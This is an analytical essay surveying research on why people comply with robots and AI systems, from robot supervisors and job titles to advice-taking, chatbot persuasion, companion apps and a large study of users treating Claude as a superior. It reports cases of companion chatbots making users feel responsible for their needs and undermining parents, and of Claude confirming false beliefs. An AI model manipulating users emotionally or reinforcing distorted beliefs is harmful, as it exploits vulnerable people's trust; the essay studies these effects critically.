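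In the first two experiments, directly changing the grounds for legitimacy also changed compliance. In the third, people gave a robot less legitimacy when left to judge for themselves. Together, these results make legitimacy the best-supported of the three explanations, though only for short online tasks with assigned leaders. They don't rule out that dominance or threatened autonomy also has an effect, and a robot that seems domineering may lose legitimacy for that reason.

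### More compliance with less perceived authority

People can comply for reasons other than legitimacy. In *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots*, Chang, Rea and colleagues (2025) wanted a robot to make people comply through its own behaviour, without a title or a human to introduce it. They began with the people who secretly operate robots in experiments like the one in Manitoba. These operators try to keep participants from suspecting that a human is in control, and to avoid making the robot look cleverer than it should. Chang and colleagues reasoned that the operators must be suppressing cues that would otherwise make people more compliant.

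They interviewed 11 researchers who had done this work. All 11 limited what the robot could say, six kept its reply times short and consistent, three restricted what it appeared to sense, and two kept its movements regular. The team then gave a Pepper robot the opposite behaviours:

- it held open-ended conversations;
- it took a random amount of time to react;
- it moved at an inconsistent speed;
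- it responded to what people were doing without looking at them.

The team showed videos of the robot to 942 people online and counted how many of its requests they complied with. People who saw the new behaviours tended to comply with more requests, even though they said the robot seemed to have less authority.

Both findings can be true, because two paths in a mediation analysis can have opposite effects. To use invented numbers again, suppose the behaviours lower perceived authority by half a point, and each point of perceived authority adds 0.4 of a request. This path lowers the robot's total by 0.2 of a request. If the same behaviours add 0.5 of a request by some other path, the robot still gains 0.3 overall.

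The other path is less clear. Chang and colleagues expected people to infer either that the robot was highly capable or that a human was involved, and they cite evidence that people show more respect for a human presence than for a robot alone. A robot that pauses unpredictably and seems to know what is happening behind it may well seem to be controlled by a person. If so, participants would have had a reason both to comply and to say that the robot itself had little authority, and the experiment measured deference to an imagined person. Participants also watched videos rather than meeting the robot, so they may have behaved differently from people in the same room.

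Chang and colleagues conclude that a robot can encourage people to comply even if they don't believe it has a legitimate right to direct them. Asking users whether they see a machine as an authority could therefore miss some of its influence. Nejat has noticed something similar among older adults in care homes, hospitals and their own homes. They do everything the robot asks and then tell the researchers, "I enjoyed it, but the robot's not for me."

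### Assistants, managers and doctors

Companies can change a machine's apparent rank by giving it a different job title, which is much easier than changing its behaviour. The titles are often a poor guide to what the software does. *When does the "assistant" heuristic work?* (Yanit, 2025) compares two therapy chatbots, Wysa and JoBot, whose makers market them as a "coach" and a "psychologist" although they do nearly the same things. In medicine, one company sells "The Ultimate Medical Assistant" and another an "AI Doctor".

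Yanit tested how such titles affect people's willingness to use a service. In one pretest and four studies, each with about 300 participants, he compared "assistant" with higher titles such as "manager" and "teacher" in scenarios with different stakes. People preferred the higher title for low-stakes household and work tasks, and also for tutoring. They preferred the assistant for managing credit, which the pretest group had rated the most critical task.

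Yanit's analysis has one more step than Cao and colleagues'. A higher title made the system seem more humanlike, which made it seem more competent, which made people more willing to use it. The indirect effect is the product of these three links. It became negative in the credit task, where the higher title made the system seem less humanlike and less competent. Yanit suggests that people who feel vulnerable protect their own status by denying human qualities to a machine that outranks them, but ratings are weak evidence for that explanation. A simpler one is that people might want a person to make the final decision about their credit, and an "assistant" sounds as though it reports to a person.

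Each study used a single level of stakes, so the reversal appears only when comparing studies with different scenarios. Lending may differ from tutoring in other ways, such as how much people already distrust the industry. Willingness to use a service also does not guarantee compliance. A customer may choose the "manager" because she expects better service and still ignore its instructions. Jeon (2022), which Yanit cites, comes closer to measuring compliance. In that study, people saw an AI agent with a higher-status title as more knowledgeable and were more willing to follow its recommendations.

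Research on healthcare also suggests that people are less willing to have a machine in charge when the stakes are high. In four studies of medical teams that combined people and robots, two of which involved live interactions with robots, Shanks, Mende and colleagues (2021) found that consumers responded less favourably when a robot led the team. The Academy of Marketing Science's *Why Who Leads a Human–Robot Team Matters* attributes this kind of reaction to people seeing robots as having less legitimate authority, not to a dislike of technology. Customers become anxious when a robot leads, and their anxiety affects whether they follow its recommendations. A clinic that calls its robot a "nurse" might therefore make patients less willing to take tablets from it, particularly if no human nurse is in sight.

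The reaction was weaker among people with a stronger "power distance belief", the view that inequality of power is normal and acceptable. They probably ask less of any leader. Because of this difference, a result from Canadian volunteers may not hold in a country, or even an army, where people are more used to hierarchy.

An AI leader's appearance may also affect its legitimacy, but there is less evidence about this. In *When Do Employees Follow AI Leaders?*, Juenke, Petri and colleagues (2025) plan to compare human and AI leaders, first through text and then through avatars. A further experiment will vary whether an AI leader is experienced or inexperienced and whether its avatar looks formal or casual. They propose that legitimacy and social presence, the sense of being with someone, will explain any differences in compliance. The paper is a research design and reports no results.

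Cui and Yasseri (2026) studied another aspect of appearance, the gender an AI manager is given. Teams of three solved a puzzle, and a manager then chose one member to receive a small bonus. Participants who got nothing reacted more negatively when the manager was an AI presented as female, although the decision was the same. People seem to apply their prejudices about human managers when they judge a machine's use of outcome control. A fair procedure for awarding bonuses would not remove that source of resistance.

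### Would familiarity wear the resistance down?

If people reject a robot's authority because they have never dealt with one before, as Saunderson suggests, a few months of sensible instructions should make them more willing to accept it. People also seem willing to hand over control when they have a reason to. Chang and colleagues cite a study in which participants preferred to give control of a team's work to a robot that had advanced scheduling algorithms.

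But people also learn about a machine's faults. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people hold conversations and make joint decisions with the robot Pepper. Participants became more suspicious when the robot made errors, especially if it was expressive in conversation. A friendly manner may lead people to expect more of a robot and then judge its mistakes more harshly. Familiarity with an unreliable robot could therefore lower its legitimacy.

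People who are used to a technology may still object to its having authority over them. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on the 2010 introduction of ClueBot, a program that detects vandalism on Wikipedia. Jason Thatcher and his co-authors found that people push back when a bot has authority over them. Thatcher explains that a human expert doing a task suddenly finds that software can "say yes or no". Wikipedia's editors were already used to software, and ClueBot had no face or voice that could seem creepy. They may have objected to losing a decision that used to be theirs, which fits the explanation based on autonomy better than the one based on novelty.

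Time alone probably wouldn't make resistance fade. People would also need evidence that the machine is good at the particular job, and some assurance that it was given the job fairly and can't use its power arbitrarily. Where they object to losing control, they would also need to keep some say. An institution can provide all of this without changing the machine. It could also fake it with a selective accuracy figure and an appeals form that nobody reads, and the experiments give no reason to think that people would always notice.

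A rise in compliance would not by itself show that people had come to accept machines in charge, as the invented numbers in the mediation example illustrate.

| | Robot's legitimacy compared with a human's | Compliance gained per point of legitimacy | Compliance lost through legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | 6 points | 6 points |
| People accept robot leaders | 0 | 6 points | None |
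| People give up objecting | −1 | 0 points | None |

Compliance recovers in both of the later cases. In one, people now see the robot as a proper leader. In the other, they consider its claim to lead no more legitimate than before but have stopped acting on that view, perhaps because they need the job or complaining achieved nothing.

People may also resist by working more slowly. SWPS University reports that in the file-renaming replication, people changed 224 files on average under a robot, compared with 355 under a human.

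A convincing test of familiarity would follow the same people for months. Researchers would randomly assign them to work under a robot, alongside a robot or under a human, since people who volunteer for a robot boss may already like robots. They would measure legitimacy, compliance and output at intervals, then introduce everyone to an unfamiliar robot leader at the end. If the people with a robot boss accepted the new robot more readily than the others did, their attitude to robots in charge would have changed, whereas accepting only the robot they knew would mean they had learned to trust that particular machine.

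The test should include some instructions that are wrong in ways people can detect. Participants who had learned when to rely on the robot would follow its good instructions and question the bad ones. If participants instead followed both kinds more often than in the first week, familiarity would have made them more obedient and worse at catching errors.

To track changes across society, researchers could repeat the Toronto experiment or Cao and colleagues' third experiment every few years, using the same script and recruitment method and including a human leader for comparison each time. The comparison matters because people's respect for bosses in general may also change. If people came to see human managers as less legitimate, the gap between robots and humans could close even though robots had gained no legitimacy.

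## How apparent competence gives an assistant authority

Unlike the robots and AI managers in those experiments, a general-purpose chatbot usually has no assigned position. Its maker calls it an assistant, and its user can ignore it or close the window. Any authority it has is therefore informal, but Earp and colleagues argue that it can still end up directing its user.

One account treats hierarchy as a way for parties with unequal authority to coordinate for their mutual benefit. On this account, hierarchy works when each party suits its role, the subordinate follows reasonable instructions, and the superior earns trust through sound judgement. If an AI system keeps performing well in some field, or appears to, its users may start following its recommendations there by default. This creates a de facto hierarchy, in which the system regularly directs its users although nobody has put it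 in charge.

The paper's main example is an AI teacher that explains things clearly, slows down when pupils look confused and sets assignments they learn from. If it then tells them to hand in their homework, they may feel obliged to obey the AI itself, in addition to any duty to the school. Because the school has already given this teacher formal authority, the example better shows how competence could strengthen an assigned role than how a system without a role could acquire authority.

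Earp and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. People may refuse to hand over important decisions because they think it is too risky or believe technology should always serve people. Authority may also require moral responsibility, in which case an AI system could only act as if it had authority, like a child ordering her older siblings about. The psychological claim could still be true, since siblings sometimes go along with such orders. But it is a prediction, and testing it requires evidence from people who are free to ignore an AI system's advice.

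### From useful answers to asking first

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about a letter from his landlord and gets a well-written reply that sounds confident. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and that the model uses the same tone for every subject. Unlike a route planner, which only gives directions, a chatbot also answers questions about tenancy law. A tenant who has no other way to check its legal advice can't tell from the tone whether the chatbot is competent to give it.

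He follows the advice and it seems to work, so he asks about a parking fine and then his tax return. After a dozen answers, he has something like a track record for the chatbot, but it is based only on whether the answers seemed useful. If the chatbot wrongly told him that he couldn't get his deposit back, he would not have claimed it or discovered the mistake, and he would count that answer as a success.

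Checking the advice about the deposit would also take time. He would have to read the regulations or ring an advice line, and after so many good answers that seems a waste of an afternoon. Automation bias usually works this way, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises research that found it to be stronger when people have a lot on their minds. Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review, which dealt mainly with software that supports clinical decisions, showed that relying too much on the software could lead users to adopt its incorrect judgements.

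Eventually the tenant asks the chatbot before he has thought about the question himself, so he has no opinion of his own to compare with its answer. He also starts asking what he should do rather than whether a clause is legal. The chatbot's epistemic authority has become practical authority. This can happen even if he doesn't think of the chatbot as his superior, although some users do come to treat a chatbot that way.

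### Measuring deference to advice

Much of the research on advice uses a judge-advisor framework, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. A participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's figure that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

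Say a woman guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears an adviser say 160 and settles on 145. She has moved 45 of the 60 sweets between the two guesses, so her weight of advice is 45/60, or 0.75. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she split the difference and 1 that she adopted it outright. The score is undefined when the adviser agrees with her first guess, because the formula would divide by zero.

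A score of 0.75 isn't necessarily too high. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the most accurate mixture of the two gives the advice this weight:

best weight = her error variance / (her error variance + adviser's error variance)

When her variance is three times the adviser's, the best weight to give the advice is 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. When the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and she has deferred too much. We can't tell from her score alone whether she showed good sense or credulity, because that depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with her.

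For questions with a fixed set of answers, researchers often measure reliance by the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their own answer for the adviser's. They also need to check whether the advice was correct, because appropriate reliance means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Someone who always switches accepts all the good advice but also adopts all the adviser's mistakes.

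### Aversion, appreciation and reputation

Before chatbots, findings on trust in algorithms seemed to conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found "algorithm aversion", in which people trust a computer less than its accuracy warrants. Logg and colleagues (2019) found "algorithm appreciation", a preference for advice from an algorithm over advice from a person.

The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. Milella and Cabitza recount in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority* (2026) that people relied more on algorithms for numerical questions with a correct answer, but more on other people when predicting how funny someone would find a joke. In other research they cite, people trusted and used algorithms more when a task seemed more objective. This pattern is harder to apply to chatbots, because people use the same system for both kinds of task.

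People may also follow a machine because of what they have heard about it. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants looked at pictures of household scenes for 30 seconds or two minutes and then answered questions about what was in them. Before answering, they could see a partner's choices. The researchers told one group that the partner was an image-classifying AI and another that it was a person, and said it was right either six or eight times in ten. In fact, it was right half the time, no better than chance.

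Participants followed the partner more when they believed it had the better reputation, and this effect was the same for the AI and the human. They also rated their own memory as less reliable when comparing it with the AI's than when comparing it with the person's, although the two partners were equally accurate. This difference disappeared in a second experiment, in which each of the partner's answers came with an estimate of how likely it was to be correct. But people went along more with answers marked "very likely", particularly when they had seen the picture only briefly, even though half of those answers were wrong too.

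### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how a language model's actual track record affects people who talk to it repeatedly. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

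The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one did each half the time. The fifth conversation tested how much influence the assistant had after building that record. Participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, except in a second, otherwise identical experiment.

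| | How often the helpful assistant persuaded people | How often the unhelpful assistant persuaded people |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People quickly learned which assistant to believe when they got feedback. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded them about half the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive without feedback, so the ten-point gap in favour of the one that was always wrong doesn't mean that people prefer bad advice.

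Participants tended to rely heavily on the model from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. This also suggests a correction to the account by Earp and colleagues, in which authority grows as a system proves itself. A user may instead give a chatbot authority by default and take it away if he later has experiences he recognises as bad, which the tenant who lost his deposit did not have.

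A good record still helped language models more than it helped human advisers. When the researchers compared the two, participants trusted the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A record of good advice can also lead people to accept a bad answer. In the first experiment, a previously helpful assistant argued for a false answer in its final conversation with 24 people, and it persuaded them significantly more often than chance.

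This was partly reasonable. The questions were so hard that students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by listening to an adviser. Unlike real users, participants also couldn't look anything up while they answered the original 30 questions. And the model had been instructed to defend wrong answers, whereas a model that makes an honest error might drop it when the user objects.

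Outside the laboratory, the feedback people get on an assistant's advice depends on the subject. A cook finds out about a bad recipe within the hour, and a programmer may see the code fail within seconds. Someone who asks a chatbot how to invest a pension might wait thirty years to see the result, and even then she won't know how the alternative would have turned out.

### Explanations and the errors people miss

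*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered test of whether explanations can be a good substitute for feedback by letting users follow an AI's reasoning and spot its flaws. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice based on each type of input (modality), a written explanation, or both.

People relied on the AI appropriately, following its advice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, in 61.8% of cases with the overall advice alone and 66.9% with everything. The rate rose because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right. They were no better at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

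Someone who had followed the AI every time would have relied on it appropriately in 75% of cases, more than any of the groups did. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Rejecting the AI's correct answers did more harm than accepting its wrong ones. This supports the argument from track records, though anyone who always defers will also accept the quarter of answers that are wrong.

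Earlier research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026) also found that explanations can make people more willing to accept recommendations, whether correct or incorrect. Sources seem more useful, because they helped people reject a language model's wrong answers. People also relied less on answers in which the model expressed uncertainty in the first person. The tenant might have rung the advice line if the chatbot had said it wasn't sure about deposits.

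### Argument or standing

Most experiments with chatbots don't separate being convinced by an argument from deferring to authority. Jones and colleagues partly separated them by giving some participants a hint that stated the assistant's answer without reasons. Conversations persuaded people substantially more than hints did, so much of the model's influence came from what it said in defence of its answer. But a record of being helpful didn't increase the influence of conversations significantly more than it increased the influence of hints. People seem to have learned that the assistant's answers were likely to be right, and they could use that knowledge whether or not an answer came with an argument.

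*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on persuasion by argument. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, who included world champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the main task, people rated out of 100 how much they agreed with a UK policy position, before and after a conversation. The AI systems moved these ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

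The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made fewer checkable factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37. Across the experiments, once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI systems.

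If people had been deferring to the AI because it was an AI, some of its advantage should have remained. The test isn't perfect, because slowing the AI also made it seem more human, so people may have deferred to it less as a machine. But their ratings of the strength of its arguments fell by more than their ratings of its human-likeness rose, so most of the advantage probably came from the amount of material in its replies.

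Yet when a stranger makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, it is hard to tell whether people are persuaded by the arguments or by the stranger's apparent standing. Nobody can check all the claims, and participants could hardly tell which partners were making things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. If so, a chatbot could gain epistemic authority in a single conversation just by appearing to know a great deal.

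That authority might not last. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. Because the effect of one conversation mostly faded, the de facto hierarchy that Earp and colleagues describe would probably last only if people used the AI regularly.

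People also acted on what the AI told them. In the last experiment, participants talked to either an AI or a fundraiser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave almost 15 pence more on average. However, they were responding to an appeal, not to anyone's claim of a right to their money.

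### An authoritative manner

A chatbot that can gain influence by seeming knowledgeable might gain more by sounding in charge. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Bots of Persuasion* with 360 people in the EU and the UK. Each person chatted for three minutes with one of eight versions of a chatbot collecting donations for a fictional wildlife charity, then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

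Each version combined an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, emotional or rational reasoning, and an authoritative or submissive style. The researchers instructed the authoritative chatbots to make firm statements, ask no questions and say "we" instead of "I". They told the submissive ones to be hesitant and apologetic.

The authoritative style had no significant effect on donations and didn't make the chatbot seem more competent or trustworthy. People found the submissive versions slightly more benevolent. But this was a weak test of authority, because many participants in the main experiment probably didn't notice which style their chatbot used. In a separate check with 193 people, only 59% correctly identified whether their chatbot was authoritative or submissive, and fewer than a quarter recognised the style when the chatbot was submissive and cheerful.

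Rational chatbots seemed more competent than emotional ones. They also used more numbers, which fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding about factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that their AI systems used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than human persuaders. Together, the experiments suggest that a chatbot gains more from supplying facts and showing no doubt than from using a commanding tone.

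People who rated the chatbot as more competent also gave more. Each extra point of perceived competence was associated with a gift about €0.92 larger, and each extra point of trust with one about €0.97 larger. People rated the chatbot after deciding how much to give, so some may have rated it highly to justify their generosity.

### Which decisions people say they would hand over

Milella and Cabitza asked 610 people in Italy how far they would defer to AI. They call this willingness "algority", short for algorithmic authority, and define it as a readiness to grant an algorithm the epistemic authority that a human expert might otherwise have. Respondents answered questions from existing scales on trust in automation, belief in the performance of automated systems, and attitudes to authority. They then considered scenarios that ranged from choosing a route to judging a criminal case.

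People who trusted automation more were slightly more inclined to defer to it. Trust correlated most strongly with the view that AI could replace experts, but the correlation was only 0.26, meaning that trust accounts for about 7% of the variation in those answers. Trust was also weakly correlated with preferring AI for criminal judgements and creditworthiness assessments, and with taking a navigation system's route over a friend's.

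The results varied by domain in ways that are hard to explain. When Milella and Cabitza split respondents into those with higher and lower trust, the two groups differed on criminal judgements, job interviews and predictions about dating, but showed no clear difference on credit or predictions about finding a job. The effects were small and there were many comparisons, so some of the pattern may be due to chance.

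Respondents who placed more importance on respect for authority were slightly less inclined to prefer AI for criminal judgements. The correlation was weak (−0.11), and it does not support the idea that people who respect judges and teachers will transfer that respect to software.

The survey is a better guide to attitudes than to behaviour, because it is easier to favour an AI judge when no real sentence is at stake. It also started with computer science students, who passed it on to others, and more than 60% of respondents were under 26. Milella and Cabitza collected the answers between November 2022 and January 2024, when few people had much experience with chatbots.

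Criminal judgement is partly a moral question, and it is especially hard to learn how far to trust an adviser on moral questions. Jones and colleagues' participants corrected their trust only when somebody showed them the right answer. A woman who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for drinking at work will see what happens next, but nobody will tell her whether she did the right thing. If she found the chatbot's advice on spreadsheets and recipes reliable, she may assume that its moral advice is too, and she will have little chance of discovering otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which AI changed people's moral views. It is harder to tell than in a quiz whether those people were deferring or had heard a good argument, because there is no agreed answer to compare with theirs.

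### Relying on a system one distrusts

*Is That Clear?* cites research that found that changing a task could change how much people relied on AI without changing how much they said they trusted it. People saw Genç and colleagues' pessimistic chatbots as less competent and less trustworthy than the optimistic ones, yet tended to give them slightly more money, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

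The cost of checking can explain a good deal of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office worker thinks her chatbot gets one figure in ten wrong. Checking a figure takes her five minutes, and an error that she misses takes 20 minutes to put right later. On average, checking saves her this much:

0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes

Checking the figure would take her five minutes and save two on average, so she uses it unchecked. If someone asked whether she trusted the chatbot, she could honestly say no. If a missed error took two hours to fix, checking would save 12 minutes on average, which would be worth the five it takes. Consistent with this, *Is That Clear?* also reports that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile.

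The calculation depends on an error rate that she has probably guessed. If she rarely checks, she learns little that would improve the guess, and the chatbot could get worse without her noticing. The calculation also counts only what she stands to lose. When a client has to pay for the mistake, she saves nothing by checking, so the figure goes into the report unchecked.

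## Users who treat a chatbot or companion as their superior

A few users seem to think that a chatbot outranks them. They call it "Master", ask its permission to go to sleep, and tell it that its judgement is better than theirs. This is authority projection, in which a user treats an AI system as a superior whose guidance is definitive. An office worker who puts a chatbot's unchecked figures in a client's report isn't doing this, because she doesn't think the chatbot outranks her. Users may project authority onto a chatbot because it appears competent, and perhaps also because they feel close to it.

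### From closeness to authority

According to attachment theory, people bond with those who seem safe and reliable. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) applies the theory to AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. A companion is available at any hour for little or no money, and users needn't worry about annoying it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes research by Xie and Pentina in which distressed and isolated people could become attached to the companion app Replika when it offered them emotional support.

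Suppose a student talks to a companion app every evening for six months. The app stores what she types, so it can bring up her exams, her mother's illness and the boyfriend who left, and none of her friends has heard about all three. If the app then tells her to drop a course, she may treat it as an epistemic authority on herself and do so, because it seems to know her better than anyone else does.

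Nearly all the information a companion app has about a user comes from her. When she complains about her sister, the app gets only her side of the quarrel, whereas a friend might have met the sister. If the app also tends to agree with her, she may mistake its repetition of her view for an independent opinion.

She may also follow the app's advice to please it. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) said their companions often expressed needs and made them feel responsible for meeting those needs. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another participant mentioned being tired of studying, the companion said it wondered whether the conversations would stop once life got better.

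It's debatable whether this is authority. Small children get their way by looking hurt, but nobody regards them as superiors. If a user gives in because she feels close to her companion, the companion has what French and Raven called referent power, which is based on identification. This becomes practical authority only if she starts to treat its wishes as reasons to act. One case in the same study comes closer, because the companion was competing with people who already had some authority over the user. When a woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her.

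Companions can also have a kind of outcome control, since users want their affection and can lose it. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) complained that their companion no longer sent gifts, flowers and poems. Research cited in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found that disruptions to an established companion could leave users feeling distressed or rejected. The company that runs the app can cause such a disruption for thousands of people with one update.

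### A week of conversations with Claude

The largest study of authority projection, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a general assistant rather than a companion app. Anthropic makes Claude, and two of the paper's four authors worked there.

The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation might disempower someone. They defined a conversation as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less consistent with her values. Deference alone doesn't meet this definition, since a patient who defers to a good doctor may end up with truer beliefs and act more effectively on what she cares about.

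A transcript seldom reveals what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which means features of a conversation that could lead to one of these outcomes. They looked for three kinds:

- reality distortion potential, as when Claude confirms a user's belief that intelligence agencies are following him;
- value judgement distortion potential, as when a user lets Claude decide whether her husband is a bad person;
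- action distortion potential, as when a user asks Claude for a break-up message and sends it word for word.

They also rated four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make harm more likely without being harmful in themselves. These were authority projection, attachment, reliance on Claude to function day to day, and vulnerability, such as after a bereavement or during a mental health crisis.

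The sample was 1,499,397 conversations picked at random from Claude's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with little relevance to the question, such as coding help, and kept 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated the rest from none to severe on all seven measures. Models also grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, using illustrative phrases rather than exact quotes.

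| Authority projection | How the user treats Claude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer | The user rejects a suggestion and explains why |
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on a particular subject | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgement than the user | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | As a sovereign, parent or god | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

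This scale measures what users say about Claude's standing, not how often they follow its suggestions. Under the rating model's instructions, someone who asks for help with twenty decisions but never calls Claude's judgement superior isn't projecting authority. The tenant who gradually stopped thinking things through himself before asking his chatbot would therefore score "none".

### How rare it is, and how well anyone can tell

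Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Anthropic gives rates for all seven measures in its own account of the research.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
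| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Moderate action distortion potential was about 75 times as common as moderate authority projection, meaning that people let Claude make personal decisions for them far more often than they call it their superior. This fits the experiment in which a Pepper robot got more compliance while seeming to have less authority. It also suggests that the people who say "Master" are a small and unusual part of a much larger group who defer.

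Averages over all conversations also obscure large differences between topics. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Oddly, severe authority projection was more common than moderate projection. Calling Claude by a title such as "Master" may be enough to put a conversation in the severe category, whereas a moderate rating requires the user to say repeatedly that Claude knows best.

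Sharma and colleagues sorted the roles that users gave Claude in 539 conversations. The most common was expert, mentor or adviser, with titles such as "Sensei". Other users treated Claude as an owner or master, a spiritual or divine figure, or a parent or partner. Those who called it "Daddy" or "husband" also made remarks such as "you know me better than I know myself", so closeness and authority sometimes go together. Many users who gave Claude hierarchical titles still occasionally disagreed with it or corrected its mistakes, at least in the moderate cases.

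The second-largest group of the 539 conversations should not have been included, because the users put themselves above Claude and made it call them "Master". Some of the genuine "Master" conversations were role-play, including pet play, and in 15 to 20 the evidence included remarks such as "Problem solved, my master" inside code or in Claude's replies. The rating instructions exempt knowing role-play from reality distortion but not from authority projection, even though someone who enjoys playing a servant may have no intention of obeying Claude.

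How much could errors like these affect the rate? To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven measures. Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. That is reassuring about common patterns, but much less so about rare ones. A rate of 1 in 3,900 means about 385 severe cases among the 110,233 conversations that Opus rated:

385 / 110,233 = 0.35%, or about 1 in 290

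If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to one ordinary conversation in 290, it would report this many cases even if nobody had projected authority onto Claude. An error that rare would probably not appear in a check of 50 conversations. The summaries leave little doubt that some cases are real, but the true rate could be well below 1 in 3,900.

Other errors lower the count. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the first filter threw out about 12% of those that the full ratings would have flagged. The rate is also measured per conversation, not per person, so a few users with many such conversations each could produce the same rate as hundreds of users with one each.

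Sharma and colleagues point out that small rates can still involve many people. At 100 million chatbot conversations a day, their rates imply about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and, by the same arithmetic, about 26,000 with severe authority projection. However, they expect rates to vary considerably between companies, so these figures can't be generalized to all chatbots.

### The link with actual harm

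The researchers also looked for signs that users had come to harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, they had done something that didn't reflect their values. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no clear cases of harm to value judgements.

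They then took the conversations that already had at least moderate disempowerment potential and calculated what share showed signs of harm:

share harmed = conversations with signs of harm / conversations with at least moderate potential

This share rose with the severity of all four amplifying factors and was most strongly associated with authority projection and attachment. The result supports the idea that a user's relationship with a chatbot changes how its advice affects her. If harm depended only on how bad the advice was, it should have mattered little whether she called Claude "Sensei" or treated it as a tool.

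But the researchers could only detect harm that users mentioned in the same conversation, and attached users are probably more likely to come back and say how things went. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in ten comes to harm, whether or not they are strongly attached. If half of the harmed users with a strong attachment mention it, but only a tenth of the other harmed users do, the researchers would find signs of harm in 5% of conversations with strongly attached users and 1% of conversations with the rest. Attachment would seem to make harm five times as likely, even though both groups were harmed at the same rate.

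This association has other possible explanations. Someone in a crisis may be more likely both to look for a saviour and to act rashly. Long conversations leave more room for both declarations of devotion and reports of disaster. The same model also rated both from the same transcript, so a remark like "I trusted you completely and look what happened" could raise both ratings. Perceived authority very likely has some effect on whether people act on advice, but this association can't show how large that effect is.

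The study also can't show that closeness comes before authority. The researchers rated each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user from confiding in Claude to obeying it, or the reverse. Someone might instead rely on Claude for advice first and become attached because the advice seemed so good.

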